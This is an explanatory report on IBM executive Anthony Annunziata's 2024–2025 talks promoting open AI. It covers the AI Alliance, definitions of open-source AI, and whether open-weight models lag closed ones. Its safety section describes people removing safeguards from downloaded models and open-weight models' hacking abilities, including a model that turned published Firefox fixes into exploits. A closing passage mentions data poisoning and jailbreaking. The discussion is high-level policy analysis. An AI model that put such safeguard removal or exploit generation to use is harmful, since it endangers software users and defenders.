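# Anthony Annunziata's talks, panels and interviews on open AI, 2023–2025

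## Who Anthony Annunziata is and what record there is

Anthony J. Annunziata is a physicist and IBM executive who directs the company's work on open innovation in artificial intelligence. He co-founded the AI Alliance, a consortium that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote AI that outsiders can use, inspect and change. By 2026 he chaired the board of its charitable arm. From mid-2024 to late 2025 he argued for open AI at a conference, on a podcast, to reporters and at a university symposium.

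His doctorate, in applied physics at Yale, was on superconducting devices and nanofabrication, according to RF SUNY's *Anthony J. Annunziata Bio*, which dates from his years in quantum computing. At IBM he led a team that developed magnetoresistive random access memory, a type of chip that stores data magnetically. He then founded the IBM Q Network, a group of companies, start-ups, universities and government laboratories that used IBM's quantum computers. In a January 2019 interview with the trade site Light Reading, archived by CERN openlab, he expected the first commercial uses of quantum computing in about five years, probably in chemistry or materials science. SXSW's *Anthony J Annunziata*, a speaker page for the 2020 festival, gave the middle of the decade as the goal for commercial use.

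He next worked in what IBM calls accelerated discovery, the use of AI and large computers to speed up scientific research. In a signed IBM Research post on 3 February 2022, he announced the company's first "Discovery Accelerator" in Canada. He then moved to open AI. Fordham University's *Keynote Speakers* credits him with driving the strategy and launch of Granite, IBM's family of open models for business use. The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata*, a 2024 speaker page, goes further and describes him as working across IBM to rebuild its product strategy on open technologies.

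Event organisers published these biographies, presumably from text that IBM or Annunziata supplied, so the credit they give him is best read as self-description. That credit varies a little, from founding the Q Network in the early biography to creating and launching IBM Quantum as a whole in the Fordham one.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical parameters that the developer sets by training. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, and run it on their own machines, though Meta has not published Llama 3's training data.

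The requirements for open-source AI are stricter. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and many researchers think they cannot really study or modify it without the training code and data. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, meets even these researchers' standard, because the institute publishes the weights, code and training data. IBM's *What is open-source AI?* sets a similar standard, on the grounds that outsiders cannot scrutinise or recreate the training without the data or code.

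People in the industry use these terms loosely and routinely call Llama "open source". The terms don't divide companies neatly either. OpenAI, the best-known seller of closed models, has also released open-weight models under the name GPT-OSS, and Annunziata's 2025 Fordham abstract lists them among the pillars of the field.

### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta announced the Alliance on 5 December 2023. Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023) put the founding membership at over 50, including AMD, Intel, Dell, Oracle, Sony, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and public bodies such as NASA and the physics laboratory CERN. The leading developers of closed models were not members. Ausick's *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI’s Good Guys* (2023) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among those absent, and Lazzaro's *Meta and IBM’s new AI Alliance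 wants to redefine the ‘open’ debate* (2023) added Google DeepMind. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic already had their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

Annunziata does not appear in the launch interviews, in which two other executives made IBM's case. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, quoted Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research, who said that the future of AI would rest on the open exchange of scientific ideas and on open technologies, and contrasted this with a technology "locked in a barrel". Sriram Raghavan, IBM's vice-president for AI research, told Lazzaro that openness should extend beyond models to data, benchmarks and the definition of safety, and that this was the right way to advance the technology and spread its benefits. Annunziata later spoke for this position. Gil has since left IBM for the US Department of Energy,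 as Government Technology's *IBM Names Jay Gambetta as Director of IBM Research* reported.

Both men stated a conviction more than they argued for it. Raghavan also declined to define "open" and wanted a working group to sort out "different levels of gradation". This may be sensible, since openness comes in degrees, but it also suited Meta, because a model that fails a yes-or-no test of openness can still get a respectable place on a scale. That summer researchers had called Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source "contested, shallow, and borderline dishonest".

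Opponents of open release objected on safety grounds. In his executive order of autumn 2023, President Biden acknowledged that publishing weights could bring large benefits to innovation, but warned that people could then remove a model's safeguards. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, expected some future systems to be too dangerous to publish, though he conceded that companies also had commercial reasons to stay closed. Chris Padilla, who ran government affairs at IBM, told O'Brien that the safety objection was "a classic regulatory capture approach", meaning that rivals were stirring up fear to get rules that favoured them. Padilla may have been right about the motives, but his reply doesn't address the risk that people could remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

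The Alliance began as a loose arrangement in which members launched and ran their own projects. It now works through two American non-profit bodies. The AI Alliance Community is a 501(c)(3), the tax category for charities, which can take tax-deductible donations but may lobby only to a limited extent. The AI Alliance Innovation Association is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations, which may lobby freely for their members' interests. AI Alliance's *Leadership*, a 2026 web page, describes the association as a fee-based body whose members shape the Alliance's standards and policy positions. Its members also belong automatically to the Community. In June 2026 the AI Alliance still listed the charity as the Open Agent Research and Education Lab and the association as the AI Open Technology and Advocacy Association. Annunziata, who remains an IBM employee, chairs the charity's board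 and sits on the association's.

Meta's role in the Alliance has become unclear. Its staff spoke at Alliance events in 2024, and Alliance members built on its Llama models, but by 2026 neither board included anyone from Meta. Yann LeCun, the Alliance's chief science advisor, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years but has left to co-found a start-up, AMI Labs. A company can remain a member without a board seat, so Meta's absence from the boards doesn't prove that it has withdrawn. But it does make it misleading to describe the Alliance of 2026 as jointly run by IBM and Meta.

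Membership has risen at every count:

- From over 50 at launch it reached 100 by 15 May 2024, as AI Alliance's *AI Open Innovation Day Tokyo* records.
- Annunziata (2024), in *Open Source AI*, the slides for a September 2024 talk, gave 117 organisations from 22 countries.
- TechFinitive's *As AI Alliance celebrates its first birthday we ask IBM* (2024) reported more than 140 in 23 countries that December.
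- The abstract for Annunziata's October 2025 keynote at Fordham had "more than 180". A Fordham official put the number at 195 in The Fordham Ram's *Fordham Hosts Symposium to Discuss Benefits and Ethical Concerns of AI*, a student newspaper's report on the same event.
- The 2026 leadership page has more than 200.

The Alliance's membership roughly doubled in the first five months, then grew by only about 40% from December 2024 to October 2025. At the start of that second period, IBM had said it would scale up the Alliance's "reach and impact" tenfold in 2025. Membership is only one measure of reach, but it is the one the Alliance quotes most, and it grew far less than that. The count is also a poor guide to activity. Fordham and Aitomatic each count as one member, but Aitomatic, a start-up, led the building of a language model for the chip industry, while Fordham's research office called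 the October 2025 symposium the university's first large joint project as a member.

### What IBM stands to gain

IBM has a commercial interest in open models. Its hybrid cloud business lets customers move work between their own servers and public ones. IBM built that business on open-source software such as Linux and Kubernetes and designed its AI platform, watsonx, to run on the hybrid cloud, according to IBM Research's *How open source paved the way for computing from anywhere*. Downloadable models fit this business because customers pay little or nothing for the model and may pay IBM for the platform, support and consulting. If they rent a closed model from a rival's cloud instead, much of that spending can go to the rival.

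Millward (2026), in *IBM CEO Krishna*, put IBM's AI business at more than $4 billion in annual recurring revenue in the first quarter of 2026, a figure that covers all of its AI sales, not only those that depend on open models. IBM can evidently make money with closed models too. In August 2026, IBM (2026) announced a partnership with OpenAI to sell and deploy AI in large companies, with joint products for finance, government, telecommunications and retail.

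None of this makes Annunziata's arguments wrong, but his claims that businesses prefer open models and that open models are as safe as closed ones need support from outside IBM. It is often unclear whether he is speaking for IBM or the Alliance. In the September 2024 slides, he both recruits members for the Alliance and advertises Granite.

### The appearances

The record contains almost nothing from Annunziata himself on open AI before September 2024. A possible exception is the Tokyo event that the AI Alliance ran with the Linux Foundation in May 2024. The Alliance reported that IBM experts spoke there but did not name them, so it is unknown whether he took part. That July, IBM's guest on the Open at Intel podcast episode *What is the AI Alliance?* (2024) was Dave Nielsen rather than Annunziata.

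The earliest statement that carries Annunziata's name is a one-sentence comment in the July 2024 announcement of SemiKong, a language model for semiconductor manufacturing. Aitomatic built the model on Llama 3 with help from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the Vietnamese firm FPT Software. In the announcement, which Silicon Semiconductor carried as *Aitomatic unveils SemiKong*, Annunziata commented that the project showed how open collaboration could bring together diverse expertise to apply AI in critical industries. Companies often draft such quotations for their executives, so the wording may not be his own. The subject is more informative, because SemiKong adds one industry's knowledge to a general open-weight model, an idea he returned to in later talks. The announcement also said that SemiKong often beat larger general-purpose models on industry tasks, but gave no scores.

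The record is fuller from September 2024, when Annunziata graded five early predictions about open-source AI at The AI Conference. In October he discussed what "open source" can mean for large models on Hackaday's podcast *FLOSS Weekly Episode 804* (2024), and in December he took reporters' questions on the Alliance's first anniversary. Fordham University's *Symposium Program* (2025) lists the keynote, "Scaling Intelligence Outward", on AI agents that their users own.

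| Date | Venue | Format | Audience | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | SemiKong launch, SEMICON West | Written comment in a company announcement | Chip industry | One sentence, in Silicon Semiconductor |
| September 2024 | The AI Conference | Talk, "Open Source AI: Status, Opportunities, and Challenges from the Enterprise Perspective" | Conference-goers, with an emphasis on companies adopting AI | 23 slides and a summary |
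| 9 October 2024 | FLOSS Weekly, episode 804 | Podcast interview with Jonathan Bennett and Dan Lynch | Listeners interested in free and open-source software | Video, audio and transcript, through Hackaday |
| 5 December 2024 | IBM Research event | Answers to reporters | Technology press | Short quotations and paraphrase in TechFinitive |
| 17 October 2025 | Symposium on Responsible AI, Fordham University, New York | Keynote | Over 260 people registered for the two days, from science, technology, law and education | Abstract and programme entry |

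The podcast is the best of these sources because Annunziata answers questions at length in his own words. His slides often give a verdict ("No.", "Many do...") without the reasoning he presumably gave aloud. TechFinitive's reporter chose which of his remarks to print. The Fordham abstract sets out what he planned to say, which is usually close to what a speaker does say, but it doesn't show what he added, dropped or conceded under questioning. Fordham was also a friendly venue, since IBM and the Alliance were among the sponsors and an IBM colleague, Peter Santhanam, chaired his session.

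The Alliance publishes many unsigned articles, which are the organisation's statements and not Annunziata's, however closely they match his views. The AI Conference's *Anthony Annunziata* also has a second, undated version, with a newer biography, "TBA" for a title and no summary. It may refer to another talk, or to an invitation that didn't lead to one, and it contains too little information to count as an appearance.

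## The September 2024 conference talk: five predictions about open-source AI

The first half of Annunziata's slides for The AI Conference is a scorecard. Annunziata listed five "early predictions" about open-source AI, without saying who had made them, and gave each a verdict of one or two words:

1. Open-source AI will fall behind proprietary systems in capability. "No."
2. Open-source AI is dangerous, while closed models are safe. "No."
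3. Open models will set off broad innovation around them, as open-source software did. "Yes."
4. Enterprises will prefer open-source AI. "Many do..."
5. Enterprises will hold off on open-source AI until the technology, the law and policy have settled. "No."

"Open source" here seems to include open-weight models, since the only model announcement among his sources is Meta's for Llama 3.1.

### What the verdicts rest on

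All five verdicts share one list of sources, so readers can't tell which source supports which verdict. Much of the list comes from companies with a commercial interest in AI. Two of the surveys are by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed, both of which had invested in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Snowflake and Databricks host two more items. Both companies sell data platforms, and each had released an open-weight model that spring. IBM and the consultancy EY supplied others. Annunziata also cited an article comparing open and proprietary models, about 1,900 IBM customer engagements in generative AI, and interviews and feedback from many of the Alliance's 117 members.

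Surveys like these record what companies said they planned to buy, which is relevant to the fourth and fifth predictions, but they don't measure how capable or dangerous a model is. Meta's announcement is relevant to capability, but Meta chose which test results to publish. People who have joined an alliance for open AI are not neutral judges of whether open AI is succeeding.

The 1,900 engagements involved real customers and covered both open and proprietary models. They could have been the best evidence if IBM had published how many customers chose each kind of model and how many of the projects reached production, but the slides give only the total. Judging by their titles, none of the items on the list is a study of safety.

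### The capability gap

The abstract for the talk was more cautious than the slide. In it, Annunziata wrote that open capabilities were "now approaching parity" with proprietary systems, which implies that they hadn't reached it. He may have explained aloud that the remaining lag was too small to matter to most businesses, which would be defensible but is a different claim from the slide's "No".

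Three months earlier, at an IBM-sponsored roundtable in New York on 5 June 2024, Duolingo's head of AI, Klinton Bicknell, gave a blunter assessment. Axios' *AI+ NY Summit 2024* (2024) reports that Bicknell ranked closed models first, models with published weights second and fully open models last. Bicknell argued that open models might never catch up, because a company that spends close to a billion dollars on training needs a return, and limiting access is one way to get it.

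Later measurements support that ranking for 2024. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, combined four benchmarks into one score and found that no open model matched GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, until DeepSeek V3 did in December 2024.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open weights came out. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest version of the model in Annunziata's sources, was 71 days behind at launch. This may be an underestimate. The 71 days lead back to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the month Raschka's comparison starts, so an older closed model could have reached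 the score before the comparison begins.

The next jump came from a closed model, OpenAI's o1-preview, released the same month as the talk. It was OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. By Raschka's measure, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 matched it 130 days later.

The gap has narrowed and widened since then but has not closed. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models with 337, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the real lag longer.

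Other measures put the lag a little higher. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, with a score gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

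The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to a test that anyone can download, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

The lag also varies by type of work. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open AI, but its *State of Open Source AI* (2026) acknowledges this fairly openly. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, debuted in first place in a ranking for building web interfaces and came within a point of OpenAI's best model on a test of command-line work. It was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional work graded by experts.

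Taken literally, the first "No" was wrong in 2024 and is wrong now. Bicknell doubted that open models would ever catch up, and so far they haven't, though they have stayed within months of the best models. A company that wants to summarise contracts may not need anything better than last spring's model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". The best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and costs fall steeply once an open model can do the same task.

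This arrangement lasts only as long as some companies give away models that are expensive to train. Annunziata relied on a Meta model for his capability claim, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service.

### Whether open weights are more dangerous

In his second answer, Annunziata rejected the statement that open AI is dangerous and closed models are safe. That commits him to very little, because the statement is false if either half is false. Someone could answer "No" while believing that every powerful model is dangerous, or that open models are much more dangerous but closed ones still carry some risk. Few people on either side claim that closed models are simply safe. The two sides disagree about how much risk a developer adds by publishing the weights, and whether the benefits are worth it.

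The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had examined this question weeks before the talk, as President Biden's 2023 executive order required. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), looked at marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what already exists. If a downloaded model helps someone do harm, but a closed model or a search engine would have helped just as much, the marginal risk is zero.

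NTIA found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. It advised the government to watch for risks and not to restrict the weights of existing models, but to keep the option of restricting some future ones. Annunziata's slides don't cite this, though it was good official support for his position, even if a lack of evidence for a risk doesn't show that the risk is small.

The case for openness starts with inspection. Outsiders can test a model far more thoroughly when they hold the weights, and some safety research is impossible without them. Users also gain control: they can run the model privately, adapt it and keep using it, because no supplier can change or withdraw their copy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, counts all of these as real benefits in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models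 on Cyber?*

Supporters also often compare open models to open-source software, where many people read the code and fix the flaws they find. The comparison holds only in part, because researchers can so far read only a little from a model's weights, and a developer who corrects a flaw can't push the correction to copies that people have already downloaded.

The case against open models starts from that same loss of control. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten its safeguards or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. Anyone, including a criminal, can then copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

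In 2024 this was largely a worry about future models. By 2026 it had become a practical problem in cybersecurity. AISI found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

Z.ai was worried enough about GLM-5.3 to delay releasing its weights by two weeks while it strengthened the controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still judged that the model had no meaningful safeguards against misuse, though they also saw benefits for defenders. They work at Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai. Ament, Edelman and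 Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which sells no such models, also reported worrying results. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, they showed that GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Closed models also pose risks. Two of them, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. But Anthropic could at first restrict Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Annunziata's first two answers are therefore in tension, because if open models didn't lag, defenders would have no time to prepare.

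Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, it removed cyberattack material from the training data and kept general coding skills. The attraction of this method is that people can strip a safeguard out of a downloaded model more easily than they can restore knowledge it never had. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gave the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

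| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

One generation of progress had nearly tripled the score, and the cuts then lowered it by about a tenth. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, so a developer probably can't remove much more without making the model worse at its main task.

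Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot also argued that open models help more organisations to secure their own software. So a leading open-weight developer now accepts that some abilities are too dangerous to publish first, but still thinks openness is good for security on the whole.

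Annunziata's "No" is still defensible despite all this because he claimed so little. The stronger claim, that open models are no more dangerous than closed ones, would be hard to defend today when it comes to hacking. AISI cautions against extending its results to other abilities.

### Innovation and enterprise adoption

The third prediction has held up best. SemiKong, the chip-industry model built on Llama 3, was already an example when Annunziata spoke. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that makes speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It also describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

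However, Chinese companies now supply many of the models that developers use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. At the 2024 roundtable, Heather Horniak of Scale AI had argued for American open models so that other countries would not have to depend on China's.

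It is harder to say whether enterprises prefer open AI, and "Many do..." was the only hedged verdict of the five. In a 2026 developer survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. The respondents were developers, not the executives who sign contracts, and they may use a model without preferring it. The overlap suggests that many teams choose models by task. This fits Lambert's forecast in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that open models will gain most in repetitive automation.

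In the same survey, though, open models moved from trial to production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and working for a larger company didn't help. Mozilla blames the tools for deploying open models. That is plausible, since only 17% of respondents complained of poor performance, while 27% named computing costs and 26% named security, privacy or compliance. But developers may also try free models more casually and so abandon more of them.

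Companies didn't wait for law and policy to settle before they tried open AI. But Annunziata wrote in his abstract that the divide between proof of concept and production was "often still large". Two years later that divide remains, and it is wider for open models. Compliance worries have slowed companies down without stopping them, so the "No" in his fifth prediction is right about trials but too strong about production.

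IBM itself has moved towards selling both kinds of model. Under its August 2026 partnership with OpenAI, it is building GPT-5.6, the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work into Consulting Advantage, the platform its consultants use with clients. It is also setting up an OpenAI practice, with thousands of consultants and engineers trained on OpenAI's products. The work includes modernising old software and defending against cyberattacks, where a few months' lead in capability can be worth paying for.

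The deal is good evidence of strong demand for closed models among the large firms that IBM serves, because a company wouldn't train thousands of people to sell something its customers don't want. It doesn't show that those firms have turned away from open models, and "Many do..." is consistent with their using both. Andy Baldwin, who runs IBM Consulting, said in the announcement that the challenge was not access to AI but integrating it securely and at scale. If Baldwin is right, the choice between open and closed matters less to IBM's customers than the slides implied.

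## Late 2024: what counts as open, and how openness is meant to earn trust

After grading the five predictions, Annunziata discussed what makes a model open. He saw a "steady convergence" on the "minimum essentials" of an open-weight model, which are its architecture, trained weights and documentation. He expected a broader definition of open-source AI systems to take longer because it depended on developers, researchers, governments and regulators. He also listed the four freedoms of open source: study, modify, use and share.

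On 28 October, the Open Source Initiative (OSI, 2024) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The OSI is the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software. Its AI definition started from the same four freedoms but set much stricter requirements.

### One model, two definitions

A programmer who wants to change a program needs the source code, because the compiled version is almost unreadable. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) therefore requires software developers to publish the form in which a programmer would prefer to make changes. For AI, OSI decided that this form has three parts: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

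Developers don't have to hand over all their data. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes:

- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and pass on. The developer must share it.
- **Public data**, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. The developer must say where it is.
- **Obtainable data**, which others can get, perhaps for a fee. The developer must again say where.
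- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records. The developer must describe it closely enough that a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

Llama 3.1, the model whose launch announcement Annunziata cited in his talk, fares very differently under the two definitions.

| Component | "Minimum essentials" | OSI definition | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required, free for any use | Published, with limits on use |
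| Architecture | Required | Required | Published |
| Documentation | Required | Required for the data | Published, but vague about the data |
| Training code | Not required | Required | Not published |
| Training data | Not required | Share what is shareable, describe the rest | Sources not disclosed |

Llama 3.1 easily meets Annunziata's definition. It fails OSI's definition on its code, data and licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported that Meta immediately rejected OSI's definition.

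IBM's Granite comes closer. IBM releases it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so the terms for the weights are not a problem. In its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), the Open Source Initiative (OSI) praised Granite and DeepSeek-R1 for progressively releasing more of their training code and infrastructure, which implies that IBM had more left to release. OSI has no official verdict on Granite because it reviews licences, not individual models. When its volunteers tested the definition on a set of models, those that passed were mostly research projects, such as OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia. Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

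Other critics wanted OSI to adopt a stricter rule requiring developers to publish all their training data. OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and rule out most medical uses. Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise, arguing that a "pristine" standard could backfire if no developer met it. It remains unsettled whether developers must provide their training data or only describe it, and a speaker in Stanford Law School's *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment* still calls data "the sticking point."

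The Alliance took the other side in *Defining Open Source AI*, an unsigned post from March 2025 or later. The post proposed a "working definition" very close to Annunziata's minimum essentials: weights, the code for the architecture and a model card, under a permissive licence. But the Alliance applied this minimum to an "Open Source foundation model", while Annunziata's slide had applied it to an "open weight model". The post also listed Llama first among its examples, though Llama's licence is hard to call permissive because it excludes the largest companies.

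The Alliance's argument is practical. Developers have built tens of thousands of variants of Llama without seeing its training data, and even OSI grants that researchers don't necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model. The Alliance adds that strict definitions may discourage companies from publishing their best models. These are good reasons to support open weights, but weaker reasons to call them open source, since Meta could publish the same files under either name.

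The name has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties, and a broad definition lets more companies qualify. The Alliance fears that a narrow definition would leave a few large firms in control of the most advanced AI. OSI is concerned that "open source" will become a marketing term and that companies will get the exemptions without offering the freedoms that justified them.

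Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold data. IBM's Dave Nielsen said on the Open at Intel podcast in mid-2024 that a company's data protects it because rivals who lack the data will struggle to reproduce the model. He added that some people avoided the phrase "open source" for AI because it means something very specific.

Annunziata was right that agreement would take time. OSI produced a definition within weeks of his talk, but a year later it was still objecting to people who used "open source AI" to mean open weights only.

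He discussed the same problem between the talk and OSI's announcement, on FLOSS Weekly's 67-minute *Episode 804* (2024), "The AI Alliance -- Asimov was Right". The show notes list the topics but not his answers or the hosts' objections. The programme returned to the subject in January 2025 with Hackaday's *FLOSS Weekly Episode 816* (2025), where Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, and Simon Phipps took questions on why AI needed a new definition and whether the definition had been controversial.

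### Three problems and their open remedies

In the second half of his September slides, Annunziata named data, evaluation and domain expertise as three "key challenges" for open-source AI. He paired them with projects that outsiders could join. By late 2026 the projects for all three had produced something, though usually less than their founders had planned.

**Data.** Developers often don't know where their training data came from or whether they may use it. To address this, the AI Alliance created the Open Trusted Data Initiative, a catalogue of datasets with clear licences and histories. Annunziata presented it in September, and the Alliance announced it in its anniversary post that December and again at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Alliance's *Open Trusted Data Initiative Launched at the AI Action Summit, Paris* uses "trusted" narrowly, to mean that a dataset's provenance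 and governance are "clear and unambiguous".

The Alliance began with the datasets on Hugging Face and discarded those that fell short. AI Alliance's *The Dataset Catalog* (2025) gives the numbers for 24 October 2025:

| Filter | Datasets left |
|---|---|
| All datasets on Hugging Face | 554,000 |
| Software can read the metadata | 493,000 |
| The metadata name a licence | 123,000 |
| The licence is identifiable | 109,000 |
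| The licence is permissive or public-domain | 95,000 |

Three-quarters of the datasets with readable metadata named no licence. This strongly supports Annunziata's diagnosis and is probably the project's most useful finding. But the filter tests only what uploaders declare. The Alliance acknowledges that it was not yet checking whether the metadata matched the data, so someone could have scraped copyrighted novels, labelled them Apache 2.0 and got them into the catalogue. A permissive label also reveals little about where the text came from, which was the original problem.

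The AI Alliance announced a steering committee for the catalogue in December 2024, but in March 2026 its *Join This Initiative!* still listed the committee as "coming soon". The project was still running in October 2026, when the Alliance described it as a catalogue of datasets "scored by trust".

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it will answer correctly again. In his slides, Annunziata called for testing and monitoring such systems in different fields, especially for safety, and referred to an Alliance working group. In December that group's work became the Trust and Safety Evaluation Initiative, which consisted of a taxonomy of what to test for, a set of tests with leaderboards, and a software package for running them. The Alliance planned to turn these into an "industry-standard community hub" in 2025.

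It has since split the work into smaller projects. One helps developers find safety tests, another maintains the software package, and a third covers testing applications built on a model. The AI Alliance states in *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* that its focus is now developer testing, such as how a programmer can write the equivalent of a unit test for a system that doesn't always give the same output. That may be more useful to a bank's software team than another leaderboard. It is also less ambitious, and the Alliance concedes in *The Evaluation Reference Stack* that the field still has no widely used standards.

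**Domain expertise.** General models know little about a particular company's products or an industry's unwritten rules. Annunziata's main remedy was InstructLab, a project from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Suppose that an insurer wants a model to understand its claims procedure:

1. Its experts supply documents about the procedure and place them in a taxonomy, a tree of subjects and skills to which anyone can propose additions.
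2. A teacher model uses this material to generate questions and answers. Annunziata's slide puts the total across a taxonomy in the millions.
3. Critic models remove questions and answers that are wrong, poor or on prohibited subjects.
4. The developers train a student model on what is left.

This method lets a few experts produce a large training set without writing it all by hand. Its weakness is that models both write and check the examples. If the teacher model gets a rule wrong and the critic model makes the same mistake, the student model will be trained on many examples that repeat the error.

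Annunziata titled two of the slides "Models as code?". In his analogy, people would improve a shared model the way programmers improve shared software, by proposing changes that others review. Red Hat's *What is InstructLab* explains that contributors could try out a rough version on a laptop, while IBM donated the computing power to retrain the full model regularly.

This shared model didn't last. On 2 September 2025 InstructLab announced that it would break the project into components, mainly to serve as a toolkit for tuning models. The tools for generating data and training models moved to a Red Hat team. By June 2026 the maintainers had archived the core package, the taxonomy and the community repository, so people can still read them but can no longer contribute.

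Lack of interest doesn't fully explain this, because people had made about 1,300 copies of the taxonomy, which is usually the first step towards proposing a change. A more likely reason is that companies don't want to share the knowledge they most want in a model. An insurer gains from a tool that teaches its procedures to its own model, but gains little from teaching them to everyone else's. SemiKong, the chip-industry model, has lasted longer as a shared project, and the Alliance still presented it as the template for other industries in October 2026.

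### The Zurich press event

Annunziata spoke to reporters about open AI and trust at IBM's Zurich laboratory, around the Alliance's first anniversary in December 2024. TechRadar's *Knowledge and community* does not quote him directly, but reports that he outlined how IBM promotes open-source AI to make AI safe and trustworthy. It also reports that he hoped models such as Granite would help companies that hold back from AI over worries about governance, privacy and trust.

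Another guest, Ivan Yamshchikov, co-founder of the French company Pleias, called openness a spectrum and summed up the argument for trusting closed models as "trust me bro". His company builds open datasets and contributes to the Alliance's data initiative, so he has a stake in the argument too. He also compared AI to the printing press, which spread books on witch-hunting as well as the Bible, and blamed the deaths that followed on the misinformation rather than the press.

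Mary-Anne Hartley, who directs a laboratory for global health and humanitarian technology, joined from a hospital in Kenya. Hartley argued that information can make up for some missing resources, and that doctors should weigh AI's risks against its benefits as they would for a new drug. For Hartley's laboratory, the biggest risk might be not using AI. Elias Zamora Sillero, chief data officer at the football club Sevilla FC, said the club had joined for "knowledge" and "community".

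IBM released Granite 3.0 on 21 October 2024, not in "early 2024" as TechRadar reported. Annunziata's September slides list only older Granite models.

The article also mentions a different source of trust, the intellectual property indemnity IBM offers customers who use Granite on its watsonx platform. IBM covers the cost if someone sues them over the model. To a company's lawyers, this may be worth more than a list of datasets. But the protection comes from IBM's contract, not from openness, and sellers of closed models, including Microsoft, offer something similar.

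### What training data can and cannot reveal

TechRadar's reporter went further than any of the quoted speakers, arguing that if people can see the data behind a model, they can judge its quality, and threats "such as data poisoning or jailbreaking would be visible".

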